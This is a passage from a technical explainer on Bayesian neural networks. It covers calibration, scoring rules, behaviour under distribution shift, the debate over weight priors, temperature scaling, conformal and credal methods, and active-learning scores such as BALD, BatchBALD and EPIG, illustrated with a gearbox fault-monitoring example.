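E[Y | Q = q] = E[ E[Y | D] | Q = q ] = E[Q | Q = q] = q

The first step uses the law of iterated expectation. Averaging Y over all cases with Q = q equals averaging within each possible dataset and then averaging the results. The second step holds because the inner average is Q by definition. So among all cases to which the model gives probability q, the event happens with frequency q.

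The proof holds for any input x, common or rare, as long as the choice of input gives no further information about the weights. A network with the right prior and likelihood would therefore stay calibrated on records unlike its training data.

But the result is an average over the prior. Some of the 104 clean machines have a true fault rate of 5% and were lucky, while others have a rate of 0.1%. The prediction of 1.9% is too low for the machines at 5% and too high for those at 0.1%. It is right only as an average across the group, and an operator with one machine has no group to average over.

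### An old machine's prior on a new machine

The proof also fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose an engineer uses records from an old machine to set a prior of Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. The plant then installs a new machine whose true fault rate is 5%, and the inspector finds 3 faulty gears among the first 50. The posterior is Beta(4, 146), with a mean of 4/150, or about 2.7%. The model predicts about 27 faulty gears in the next 1,000, but the plant gets about 50.

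The calculation is correct. Beta(1, 99) gave fault rates of 5% or more a probability of only 0.6%, so the new machine is a very unusual case under that prior. More data will correct the error, but slowly, because the prior counts for as much as 100 earlier gears. At a true rate of 5%, the posterior mean typically needs about 700 gears to come within half a percentage point of the truth. A uniform prior overestimates the rate instead, giving 7.7% from the same 3 faults in 50.

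An engineer can check a prior fault rate against maintenance records, but not a prior over a network's weights. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) lists the design of suitable priors and likelihoods among the complications that have held the method back. Engineers can't rely on the proof for a real network, so they have to measure its calibration.

### Measuring calibration

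The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins by the probability that the network gives to its top class, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, the tester compares the average stated probability with the share of correct predictions. ECE is the average gap, with each bin b weighted by its share of the N predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

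The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the network assigns 81% confidence to half the records in the 80–90% bin and 89% to the other half, but is right on 89% of the first half and 81% of the second. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin's error is zero, even though every assigned probability is off by 8 percentage points. Splitting the bin at 85% raises the measured error to 8 points.

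*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that binning can also make ECE sensitive to small test sets. If a network states 90% and is right 90% of the time in the long run, a bin of ten records will still show a gap of about 7 percentage points on average by chance. ECE also uses only the top class's probability. For a gearbox monitor, that class is nearly always "healthy", so a low ECE is weak evidence that the fault probabilities are well calibrated.

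Two other measures compare each prediction with its outcome and need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of a fault and y is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The log score is the average of −log(p), where p is now the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Both measures are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) distinguishes such rules, which assess the full predictive distribution, from calibration metrics such as ECE.

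Two perfectly calibrated monitors can have different Brier and log scores. If 20 of 1,000 records come from faulty gearboxes, monitor A might give every record a 2% chance of a fault, while monitor B gives 50% to 40 records, including all the faulty ones, and 0% to the rest. The Brier score is about 0.020 for A and 0.010 for B, and the log score is about 0.098 for A and 0.028 for B. B's scores are lower, and therefore better, because it separates the suspicious records from the others.

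The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a fault occurs after a model gave it a chance of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the log penalty doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.998 to almost 1.

For a numerical prediction, such as a bearing's temperature, the tester checks interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Intervals stated at 90% should contain about 90% of the true values. The tester also needs to check the intervals' width, because intervals wide enough to include every possible temperature have perfect coverage. Good overall coverage can also occur when coverage is poor in one part of the data. If 80% of the records come from low load with 98% coverage and 20% from medium load with 58% coverage, overall coverage is 90%.

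All of these measures are unreliable when labelled data are scarce. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six kinds of model on five regression datasets, with training sets of 30 to 500 examples. They repeated each combination on 50 random training samples and scored every model on a fixed test set. With 50 training examples, the coverage of 90% intervals from Monte Carlo dropout had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across samples. For SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected late in training, the standard deviation was 16.9 points.

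The ranking of methods also changed with the number of training examples. Zhan and colleagues used a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, and calculated the probability that dropout was better than a deep ensemble. On their synthetic data, this probability was 1% with 30 training examples and practically 100% with 50. On building-energy data, it was practically 100% with 50 examples and 2% with 200. An engineer who compares two methods once on 50 labelled records may well choose the wrong one. The large benchmarks avoid this noise, but they use thousands of labelled examples, so their rankings may not carry over to a plant that has dozens.

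### Calibration when the conditions change

A test on held-out records from the same machines and months as the training data shows only that the network is calibrated in those conditions. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift, where the data a model receives after deployment differ from its training data. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, and deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods.

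More recent tests of ensembles have produced largely similar results. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration. The predictions of BatchEnsemble's members hardly differed, and its calibration was only marginally better than a single network's.

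Tests on natural shifts are more informative than tests on artificial blur and noise, which poorly represent how a plant changes. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks in which the test images came from different scanners, hospitals, populations or places. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whatever other correction the team applied. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data. The study did not test Bayesian training methods, so its results support ensembles but not Bayesian methods more broadly.

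The test most similar to machine monitoring used laboratory rodents. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice to identify sleep stages from four-second windows of three-channel electrical signals. They then tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on five other groups of animals, which differed from the training mice in genotype, laboratory or species, and in some cases also in recording equipment. Moving a gearbox monitor from the site where it was trained to another site would involve a similar mix of changes.

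Averaging over several weight settings generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted groups compared with a single network, but brought only modest gains on ordinary mice. The best methods combined networks from separate training runs, as deep ensembles do, and outperformed the methods that explore a single peak of the posterior. The averaged models were also often better at detecting unfamiliar recordings and signal artefacts, but not at detecting windows on which two human scorers disagreed, perhaps because such disagreement is mostly aleatoric. Four of the five shifted groups had only four to eight recordings each, so the results for any one group are rough.

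A method can be better calibrated than a single network and still be poorly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained satellite-image networks on images with added cloud. Under heavy cloud, one network's calibration error was 0.400, an average gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which is encouraging for Bayesian methods, but the network was still far from calibrated.

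### Weights that the data never touch

A more accurate posterior does not guarantee better behaviour under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can do worse than ordinary training in this setting, even though it approximates the posterior closely. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a network averaged over Hamiltonian samples was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the Bayesian average was over 5 points better on clean photographs.

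The cause is easiest to see in images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A neuron in the first layer computes φ(Σ x_i w_i + b), where x_i is the brightness of pixel i. If x_i is zero in every training image, the weight w_i doesn't affect the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior, however many images there are. When noise brightens that pixel in a test image, the network multiplies its value by a random draw from the prior and passes the result on.

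An ordinary network avoids this problem because training with a penalty on large weights pushes w_i to zero, so the network ignores the pixel. A deep ensemble avoids it too, since it is a group of ordinary networks. On digit images with artificial fog or extra brightness, an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy, while one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing.

Izmailov and colleagues show that any exact linear relation among the inputs has the same effect as black corners, which are a special case. Suppose two temperature sensors on a gearbox always gave the same reading during training. The data then fix the sum of their weights but leave the difference distributed as in the prior. If one sensor drifts in service, the network multiplies the gap between the readings by an essentially random number.

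This is consistent with the calibration proof, which covers unusual inputs only if the prior is right. A standard Gaussian prior makes it quite plausible that a corner pixel has a large effect, which is wrong for images of digits. The paper's remedy is a prior with a small variance for weights in the directions along which the training inputs never vary. This prior improves accuracy under distribution shift, but a reading unlike any in the training data then tends to have little effect on the network's output, and a plant operator would probably prefer a warning.

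### Error that the spread leaves out

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025, revised 2026) raises a more general objection. If we repeatedly drew a new training set from the same source and trained a network on each, the expected squared error at a given input would have three parts: noise in the outcome, squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the networks' average prediction, and variance is the spread of their predictions around that average. Both come from lack of knowledge, so both belong to epistemic uncertainty.

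The variance has two sources of its own. If D is the dataset and γ stands for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, then

Var(ŷ) = E_D[ Var_γ(ŷ | D) ] + Var_D( E_γ[ŷ | D] )

Disagreement within a deep ensemble measures only the spread between networks trained on the same data from different random starts. It does not measure how much the average prediction would change with a different training dataset.

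The bias does not appear in the disagreement, and it can be mistaken for aleatoric uncertainty. A network that predicts its own noise level learns that level from its errors, so a systematic error raises the predicted noise. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is always 0.3 too low, the network will learn a noise level of √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32. An engineer who saw this high aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that more data cannot help in that region, when in fact more data are needed there.

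Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both effects on a one-dimensional curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble's predictions were clearly wrong, its noise estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate was low. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The spread of a ten-member ensemble underestimated this variance, as did the other methods they tested, including ensembles whose members each train on a resampled version of the data.

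The objection about variance is weaker against an exact posterior than against an ensemble. A posterior is meant to describe the uncertainty that remains after observing one dataset, not the variation between hypothetical datasets. The Beta(1, 51) posterior has a sensible width even though the inspector collected only one sample of gears.

The objection about bias applies to both. If the engineer with the Beta(1, 99) prior inspected many samples of 50 gears from the new machine, the resulting estimates would average 2.3%, which is 2.7 percentage points below the true rate. After 3 faults in 50, the posterior's standard deviation is only 1.3 percentage points, and the calculation does not reveal the bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical work as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

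### The dispute over vague priors

Almost every failure described so far can be traced to the prior, which researchers debated publicly around the end of 2019. The debate began on Twitter, where Carles Gelada claimed that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson, of New York University, wrote a defence, and Gelada and Buckman then set out the criticism in a blog post.

Critics of Bayesian deep learning agree that epistemic uncertainty is valuable and that Bayes' theorem is sound. They object that nobody knows the real distribution of the functions that solve classification tasks, so practitioners substitute an arbitrary one, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight. They also point out that a large network can fit a training set perfectly and still be wrong everywhere else. Researchers can produce such a network on purpose by adding wrongly labelled examples to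 the correct ones and training until it fits them all.

This bad function and one that generalises both fit the correct examples perfectly, so each has a likelihood of 1. If the prior also gives them similar probability, then so does the posterior. Further data would rule out this bad function, but another would always fit the new data and go wrong elsewhere. Under such a prior, the model could never become more certain about a record outside its training set. Gelada and Buckman suspect that Gaussian priors on weights have this problem, because training barely moves the weights from their starting values and a Gaussian gives nearby points similar probability. They also suggest, while admitting that this is speculation, that Bayesian networks may work in practice only because the approximations are so far from the true posterior.

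*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) gives the fullest version of the defence. The prior that matters is the one over functions, and a vague prior over weights does not produce a vague prior over functions, because the architecture adds a great deal of structure. A convolutional network, for example, treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. A network's ability to fit random labels shows which functions are possible under the prior, but not how probable they are.

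Wilson also argues that good solutions lie in broad, flat regions of weight space, which take up far more volume than bad solutions. Comparing one good function with one bad one leaves out this difference in volume. If the good settings fill 1,000 times the volume of the bad ones, and every setting has the same density, the good ones receive 99.9% of the posterior. Wilson adds that the alternative, ordinary training, puts all the probability on one weight setting, which is a stronger assumption than a vague prior.

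Later evidence counts against the speculation about approximations. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples described earlier came close to the true posterior for a network with a simple Gaussian prior, and classified almost 90% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. That would be impossible if the prior favoured bad functions as much as good ones. But the black corner pixels support the central complaint. The same kind of prior generalised well to familiar photographs but behaved badly on corrupted ones, where an operator most needs the uncertainty estimates. Gelada and Buckman reasonably demand that advocates show evidence for their priors, and Wilson's argument about volume does not provide that evidence for conditions outside the training data.

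### Temperature scaling

Instead of defending the prior, an engineer can correct the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling does this with one fitted number, T:

p = softmax(z / T)

Here z stands for the raw scores, and the engineer chooses the T that gives the best log score on the held-out records. T acts only on the outputs and is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 10, the stated probability of the top class is 99.995%. With T = 4, the difference becomes 2.5 and the probability falls to 92.4%. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

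The method has no formal guarantee. It finds the best single correction for the held-out records, but one number cannot fix a network that is overconfident at high load and underconfident at low load. The correction also doesn't account for conditions missing from those records. In the satellite test, scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the error under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it.

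Roschewitz and colleagues added texture images unrelated to the task to the held-out set, in a quantity equal to about 10% of it. This improved single networks' calibration under natural shifts on all eight tasks, but sometimes worsened it on familiar data. Adding the images often made ensembles' calibration worse, and scaling each member separately before averaging worked better.

### Conformal prediction

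Conformal prediction does have a guarantee, and it needs neither a correct prior nor a correct model. Suppose a network predicts bearing temperatures, and the engineer has 99 labelled records that played no part in training. The steps for a 90% interval are:

1. Calculate the size of the network's error on each of the 99 records.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 4 °C.
3. For each new record, report the network's prediction plus or minus 4 °C.

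The new record's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. In general, with n held-out records and a target of 1 − α, the engineer takes the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out records and the new one is equally probable. Bearing wear breaks this condition because later records differ systematically from earlier ones. A new supplier, a move to another site, or choosing the held-out records by active learning also breaks it.

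The guarantee is also an average over records, so coverage can still be poor at medium load if it is high elsewhere. In the simplest form, the interval has the same width for every record. An engineer can make the width vary by dividing each error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting, which uses the Bayesian estimate without relying on its absolute size. High coverage targets need a lot of data. For example, a 99.9% interval is infinite with fewer than 999 held-out records.

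Jiménez and colleagues add that conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An engineer therefore can't tell from a wide interval whether to collect more labels or install a better sensor.

### A set of priors instead of one

Credal methods replace the single prior with a credal set, which contains several priors and every weighted mixture of them. For the new machine, the set might range from the old machine's Beta(1, 99) to the uniform Beta(1, 1). After 3 faults in 50, the posterior means range from 2.7% to 7.7%, so a cautious engineer would plan for 7.7%. The true rate of 5% lies within this range.

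The range still depends on which priors are in the set. If the second prior had been Beta(1, 199), from another reliable old machine, the range would have been 1.6% to 2.7% and would have excluded the true value.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) extends this to neural networks. The user picks K priors and S likelihoods, which can represent different network architectures. The method computes an approximate posterior for every pair and keeps the K × S predictive distributions separate instead of averaging them. For each distribution, it finds the smallest set of outcomes with a probability of at least 1 − α, and it outputs the union of these sets. Every distribution in the credal set gives that union a probability of at least 1 − α.

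The method also has its own way of splitting uncertainty, based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. It treats the lowest entropy in the set as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference between the highest and lowest as epistemic uncertainty. Caprio and colleagues suggest two to five priors and two to five likelihoods, which gives 4 to 25 posteriors.

This guarantee covers only the distributions in the set, so it doesn't ensure that the answer is right as often as stated. If none of the priors and likelihoods resembles reality, an outcome set with a stated probability of 90% could contain the true outcome far less often. Caprio and colleagues prove that the set of distributions is at least as close to the true distribution as any single member is, but this follows from the definition of distance to a set. In their image tests, they approximated the posteriors with mean-field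 variational inference, so the guarantee there holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

In those tests, the team trained four networks per dataset with the same architecture but different random seeds, and rejected the most uncertain predictions on corrupted images. Averaged over rejection rates and corruption levels, accuracy was about 3 points higher than for an ordinary average of Bayesian networks on two datasets and practically the same on the other two. Four random seeds cover only a narrow range of prior beliefs, so this is a weak test of the main idea. The team compared the method only with other Bayesian ones, arguing that a comparison with conformal prediction would be hard to justify.

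The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* (2025) quotes Caprio as calling this kind of transparency "the foundation for certifiable autonomy in cars, insulin pumps, and beyond". A certifier would still have to ask how the engineer chose the set of priors and check the answer against records from the intended conditions of use.

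## How uncertainty selects the next data to label

Choosing which data to label requires only a sensible ranking of the unlabeled pool. The standard score for this ranking is BALD, which measures how much information a label is expected to provide about the model's weights. Most later methods keep BALD's basic form and change a part that fails in practice.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain labels

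BALD is based on entropy:

H[y] = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the label is certain and log 2, or about 0.693 nats, when "fault" and "healthy" are equally likely.

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three criteria for choosing a measurement, depending on what the experimenter wants to learn about. If that is the weights, the value of labelling record x is the expected fall in their entropy:

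H[w | D] − E_y[ H[w | y, x, D] ]

The first term is the current uncertainty about the weights w. The second is the uncertainty that would remain once the label y was known, averaged over the model's predicted distribution of y.

This is hard to compute for a neural network. The entropy of a distribution over millions of weights can only be crudely approximated, and every possible label of every record needs its own updated posterior. With 10,000 unlabelled records and three gearbox conditions, choosing a single record takes 30,000 updates.

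Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by rearranging the formula. Bayes' theorem can be written as

p(w | y, x, D) / p(w | D) = p(y | x, w) / p(y | x, D)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over the weights and the possible labels. The left side becomes the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, and the right side becomes

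I[y; w | x, D] = H[y | x, D] − E_w[ H[y | x, w] ]

This quantity, the mutual information between the label and the weights, is the BALD score. Both entropies are now computed over the label, which has only three possible values for the gearbox, and one posterior is enough to score the whole pool.

In the earlier example, two weight settings, A and B, are equally probable. Both give one record a 50% chance of a fault, so the average prediction and each setting's own prediction have an entropy of 0.693, and the score is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. For the other record, A gives a 95% chance and B gives 5%. The average prediction again has an entropy of 0.693, but each setting's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.199, so the score is about 0.495.

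The original formula gives the same answer. Before the label arrives, A and B are equally probable, so the entropy of the weights is 0.693 nats. A becomes 95% probable if the specialist finds a fault in the disputed gearbox, and B becomes 95% probable if the gearbox is healthy. The remaining entropy is about 0.199 nats in both cases, so the label reduces the entropy by about 0.495 nats. A label for the record on which A and B agree would leave them both at 50%, so the entropy would not change.

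Entropy alone would rank the two records equally, since it uses only the average prediction. The problem gets worse as labelling goes on, because the predictions from different weight settings gradually become more alike, and entropy falls for the records on which they differed. A truly ambiguous record keeps an entropy of 0.693 however many similar ones the specialist has labelled, so such records take up a growing share of the labelling budget. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which an entropy rule repeatedly selected points in noisy regions and near the boundary between classes. The rule came from regression problems in which the noise is the same everywhere, so the second term of BALD is constant and leaving it out does not change the ranking.

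BALD assumes that the true explanation is among the hypotheses under consideration. MacKay's earlier criteria all make the same assumption, and he thought it might prove to be their main weakness. For the gearbox, none of the hypotheses includes a cracked tooth. If every plausible weight setting confidently classifies a cracked tooth's vibration as healthy, the BALD score is close to zero and the record never reaches the specialist.

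### The 2017 image experiment

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, brought BALD to deep networks by using Monte Carlo dropout as the approximate posterior. If p_ct is the probability of class c on pass t of T, and p̄_c is its average over the passes, the estimated score is

−Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_ct log p_ct

Scoring the pool therefore takes T forward passes per image and no additional training. But dropout's uncertainty estimate may not rise in gaps between clusters of training data, so images there can get low scores even though the network was trained on few similar examples.

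The team tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit. At each of 100 steps, they labelled and added the ten highest-scoring unlabelled images, then reset the network and retrained it. They ran the experiment three times and compared BALD with three other scores and with random selection.

| Acquisition function | What it measures | Acquired images for 10% error | Acquired images for 5% error |
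|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | One minus the highest average class probability | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | Expected information about the weights | 145 | 335 |
| Maximum entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | Spread of the class probabilities across passes | 230 | 695 |
| Random | Nothing | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer images than random selection to reach 5% error. Variation ratios, which do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, needed fewer still, and maximum entropy was close behind. The mean standard deviation, which does measure disagreement between passes, did little better than random selection at first. With three repetitions, the 40-image gap between BALD and variation ratios is not strong evidence for either. The experiment supports choosing uncertain images, but not BALD's way of measuring uncertainty in particular.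 One likely reason is that few handwritten digits are truly ambiguous, so an entropy rule wastes few labels on noisy images.

MNIST is also a very easy dataset, and savings of this size may not persist on harder data. The counts leave out another 100 labelled images that the team used to tune the network, a considerable addition for an operator who can label only about 300.

To test whether the Bayesian part mattered, Gal and colleagues repeated the experiment with dropout switched off during scoring and testing. Accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off lower. This comparison shows very little about BALD, because every image scores exactly zero when the weights are fixed. The comparisons for entropy and variation ratios are more informative, but dropout also affected the test predictions, so part of the gain may have come from averaging those predictions rather than from choosing better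 images.

Active learning was not clearly the best use of the unlabelled images either. With 1,000 labelled digits and a larger tuning set, BALD reached 1.80% error and variation ratios 1.64%, against 4.66% for random selection. A semi-supervised network, which also trains on the unlabelled images, reached 0.84% with the same number of labels. The comparison is not quite fair because that network used a larger model, but such methods are also worth considering for an operator with years of unlabelled vibration data.

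The second test was closer to an industrial problem because the important class was rare. The team used 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 were malignant, and set aside 100 malignant and 100 benign ones for testing. They started from 100 labelled photographs, which left a pool of 600 with only 53 malignant cases. BALD found the malignant cases faster than random selection, and the network trained on its selections improved sooner at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. After four steps of 100 labels each, that network did better than one trained on all the available labels. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD may have avoided photographs with unreliable labels.

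Variation ratios, the best method on digits, were useless on the medical images because they gave every photograph in the pool the same score. Results from one dataset are therefore a poor guide to which acquisition function to use on another. Even the results for BALD varied widely between the two random test sets.

### Batches full of near-duplicates

Gal and colleagues labelled images in batches because retraining a network after every label takes too long. Experts also prefer to look at many records in one sitting. But the ten records with the highest scores may be nearly identical. A gearbox that runs steadily all afternoon produces hundreds of similar one-minute vibration records, and if one of them has a high score, the others do too.

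Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, scored the batch as a whole:

I[y_1, …, y_b; w | x_1, …, x_b, D] = H[y_1, …, y_b | x_1, …, x_b, D] − Σ_i E_w[ H[y_i | x_i, w] ]

Suppose the batch contains two copies of the record on which settings A and B gave 95% and 5%. Adding their BALD scores gives 0.989 nats. But the two labels will usually be the same, so their joint entropy is only 1.007 nats, and subtracting 0.199 for each copy leaves a batch score of about 0.610. The second copy adds only 0.115, and only because it gives some protection against a misleading first label. Any record that adds more than 0.115 is a better second choice.

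Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one record at a time. They start with the record that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly add the one that raises the batch score most. Each added record raises the score by less as the batch grows, and for scores with this property, the method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible batch score. The score measures information under the model, so the guarantee does not extend to accuracy.

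Calculating the joint entropy takes a lot of computation because ten images with ten classes have ten billion possible label combinations. Kirsch and colleagues sum over all the combinations for roughly the first four images, then estimate the entropy from 10,000 random ones. Every image must also go through the network with the same dropout patterns, or the calculation will not capture the dependence between labels.

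The estimated score also cannot exceed log k, where k is the number of weight settings sampled, because the most we can learn from a batch is which of the k settings is correct. With ten samples, the limit is 2.3 nats. Once a batch's score is close to this limit, the estimate can hardly distinguish between candidates for the next record.

BatchBALD solved the problem it was meant to solve. The team made three slightly noisy copies of every MNIST digit and selected images in batches of ten. Ordinary BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random selection, but ordinary BALD did not, even without added copies. The gain was smaller on CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 photographs, where the team adapted a pretrained network. BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, while BALD needed 1,330.

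On the original MNIST, BatchBALD typically reached 95% accuracy with 200 images and BALD with 250. The 2017 paper had reported 335 for BALD. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this reduction of 85 images to differences in the network, its settings and the retraining. It is larger than the reduction of 50 from switching from BALD to BatchBALD.

They also warn that BALD and BatchBALD do not work well when some classes are much more common than others in the test data, because both are designed to learn about all the classes. Gearbox data are extremely unbalanced. An operator who cares mostly about rare faults might accept lower overall accuracy for better fault detection, but these tests did not measure that trade-off.

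### Random choice weighted by the scores

BatchBALD becomes impractical for large batches. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), by a team that includes two of BatchBALD's developers, reports how long it took to choose from 10,000 images in ten classes. Selecting the images with the highest BALD scores took 0.2 seconds. BatchBALD took over nine minutes for a batch of 10 and more than eight hours for a batch of 500. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents Large BatchBALD, an approximation that aims for similar quality in much less time on large batches.

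The stochastic method avoids the joint calculation altogether. If the network could be retrained after every label, the ranking of the remaining records would keep changing, so the current ranking becomes a worse guide with each label. The computer can allow for this by drawing records at random, with higher chances for higher scores. If s is a record's BALD score, r is its rank and β is a number that the user sets, the chance of drawing it is proportional to one of three quantities:

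- softmax: e^(βs)
- power: s^β
- soft-rank: r^(−β)

A very high β selects the records with the top scores, and β = 0 selects records at random. The power version never draws a record with a score of zero. The soft-rank version is useful when the order of the scores is reliable but their sizes are not.

Suppose the pool contains 100 near-duplicates with a score of 0.4 and 900 varied records with a score of 0.1. Taking the top ten fills the batch with duplicates. With the power version and β = 1, the duplicates have a combined weight of 40 and the others 90, so a batch of ten contains about three duplicates. The batch is more varied because records with lower scores can also be selected, although the calculation does not check whether two records are alike.

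The random draw adds almost no computing time. On MNIST with four copies of every digit, the power and soft-rank versions performed nearly as well as BatchBALD, and they beat it after Kirsch and colleagues tuned β. On MIO-TCD, a set of traffic-camera images, the power version beat ordinary BALD and matched BADGE, a slower method that uses clustering to make batches varied. The team concluded that there is no reason in practice to simply take the top-scoring points.

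The advice is reasonable for any operator who labels in batches, since the method takes little effort to try. But the result that beat BatchBALD depended on tuning β, and an operator usually has only one labelling budget. Repeating the labelling campaign to find the best β would use up the labels that active learning was supposed to save.

### Information that helps the predictions

A varied batch can still contain labels that are useless for the task. Suppose a pool includes records from a factory test in which engineers deliberately overloaded the gearbox. Settings A and B may make very different predictions for those records but the same predictions for every condition the gearbox will meet in service. BALD gives the overload records a high score because a label would show which setting is right, but knowing that would not improve the operator's predictions in service.

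*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case, in which a Gaussian process predicts a smooth curve between 0 and 1 from measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements become more numerous and farther from that interval. The information they provide about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information they provide about its values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

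Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The user supplies a sample of target inputs x*, which represent the conditions in which the model will make predictions. EPIG is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label y* of a randomly chosen target:

EPIG(x) = E[ H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y] ]

The average is over the target inputs and the possible labels y of the candidate record x. In the overload example, EPIG is zero because the label has no effect on any prediction the operator needs. If A and B also gave 95% and 5% for every record in service, EPIG would be about 0.379 nats. If they disagreed this way on only a tenth of the service records and agreed on the rest, it would be about 0.038 nats. BALD is 0.495 nats in all three cases.

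Calculating EPIG doesn't require retraining the network. For each pair of a candidate and a target, the computer multiplies their class probabilities under each sampled weight setting and averages the products. This gives the joint probabilities of the two labels, which it compares with the probabilities that would apply if the labels were unrelated. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of targets. With 100 targets and three classes, EPIG takes roughly 300 times as much as BALD once the network has processed the inputs, but the individual calculations are simple.

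Bickford Smith and colleagues found that a larger pool made BALD's results worse, even though the extra inputs came from the same source. A larger pool contains more unusual inputs, and BALD tends to select them. This seriously weakens the standard argument for active learning, that unlabelled data are plentiful. EPIG often led to better predictions than BALD across several datasets and models. The gains were largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the task, but EPIG also did better when the pool matched the target inputs.

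The choice of targets then becomes important. If the operator has no better sample, the computer can draw targets from the pool. It can also draw them from records that nobody can label, for example because another company owns them. If the class proportions in the pool are wrong, the user can state the right ones and the computer can reweight the sample using the network's predictions. None of this helps with conditions the operator has not thought of, because a new fault that does not appear among the targets contributes nothing to the score.

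### Starting from the cost of errors

EPIG averages over the targets, so if faults make up 1% of them, they get 1% of the weight. For a gearbox that could injure people, a missed fault matters far more than that weight reflects. In information-based design, the choice of data doesn't depend on the losses attached to later decisions, which MacKay described as a distinctive feature. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) treats this as a shortcoming.

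They start from a loss function ℓ(z, a), which gives the cost of taking action a when the true state is z. The uncertainty in a set of beliefs p is then the expected cost of the best available action:

h[p] = min_a E_p[ ℓ(z, a) ]

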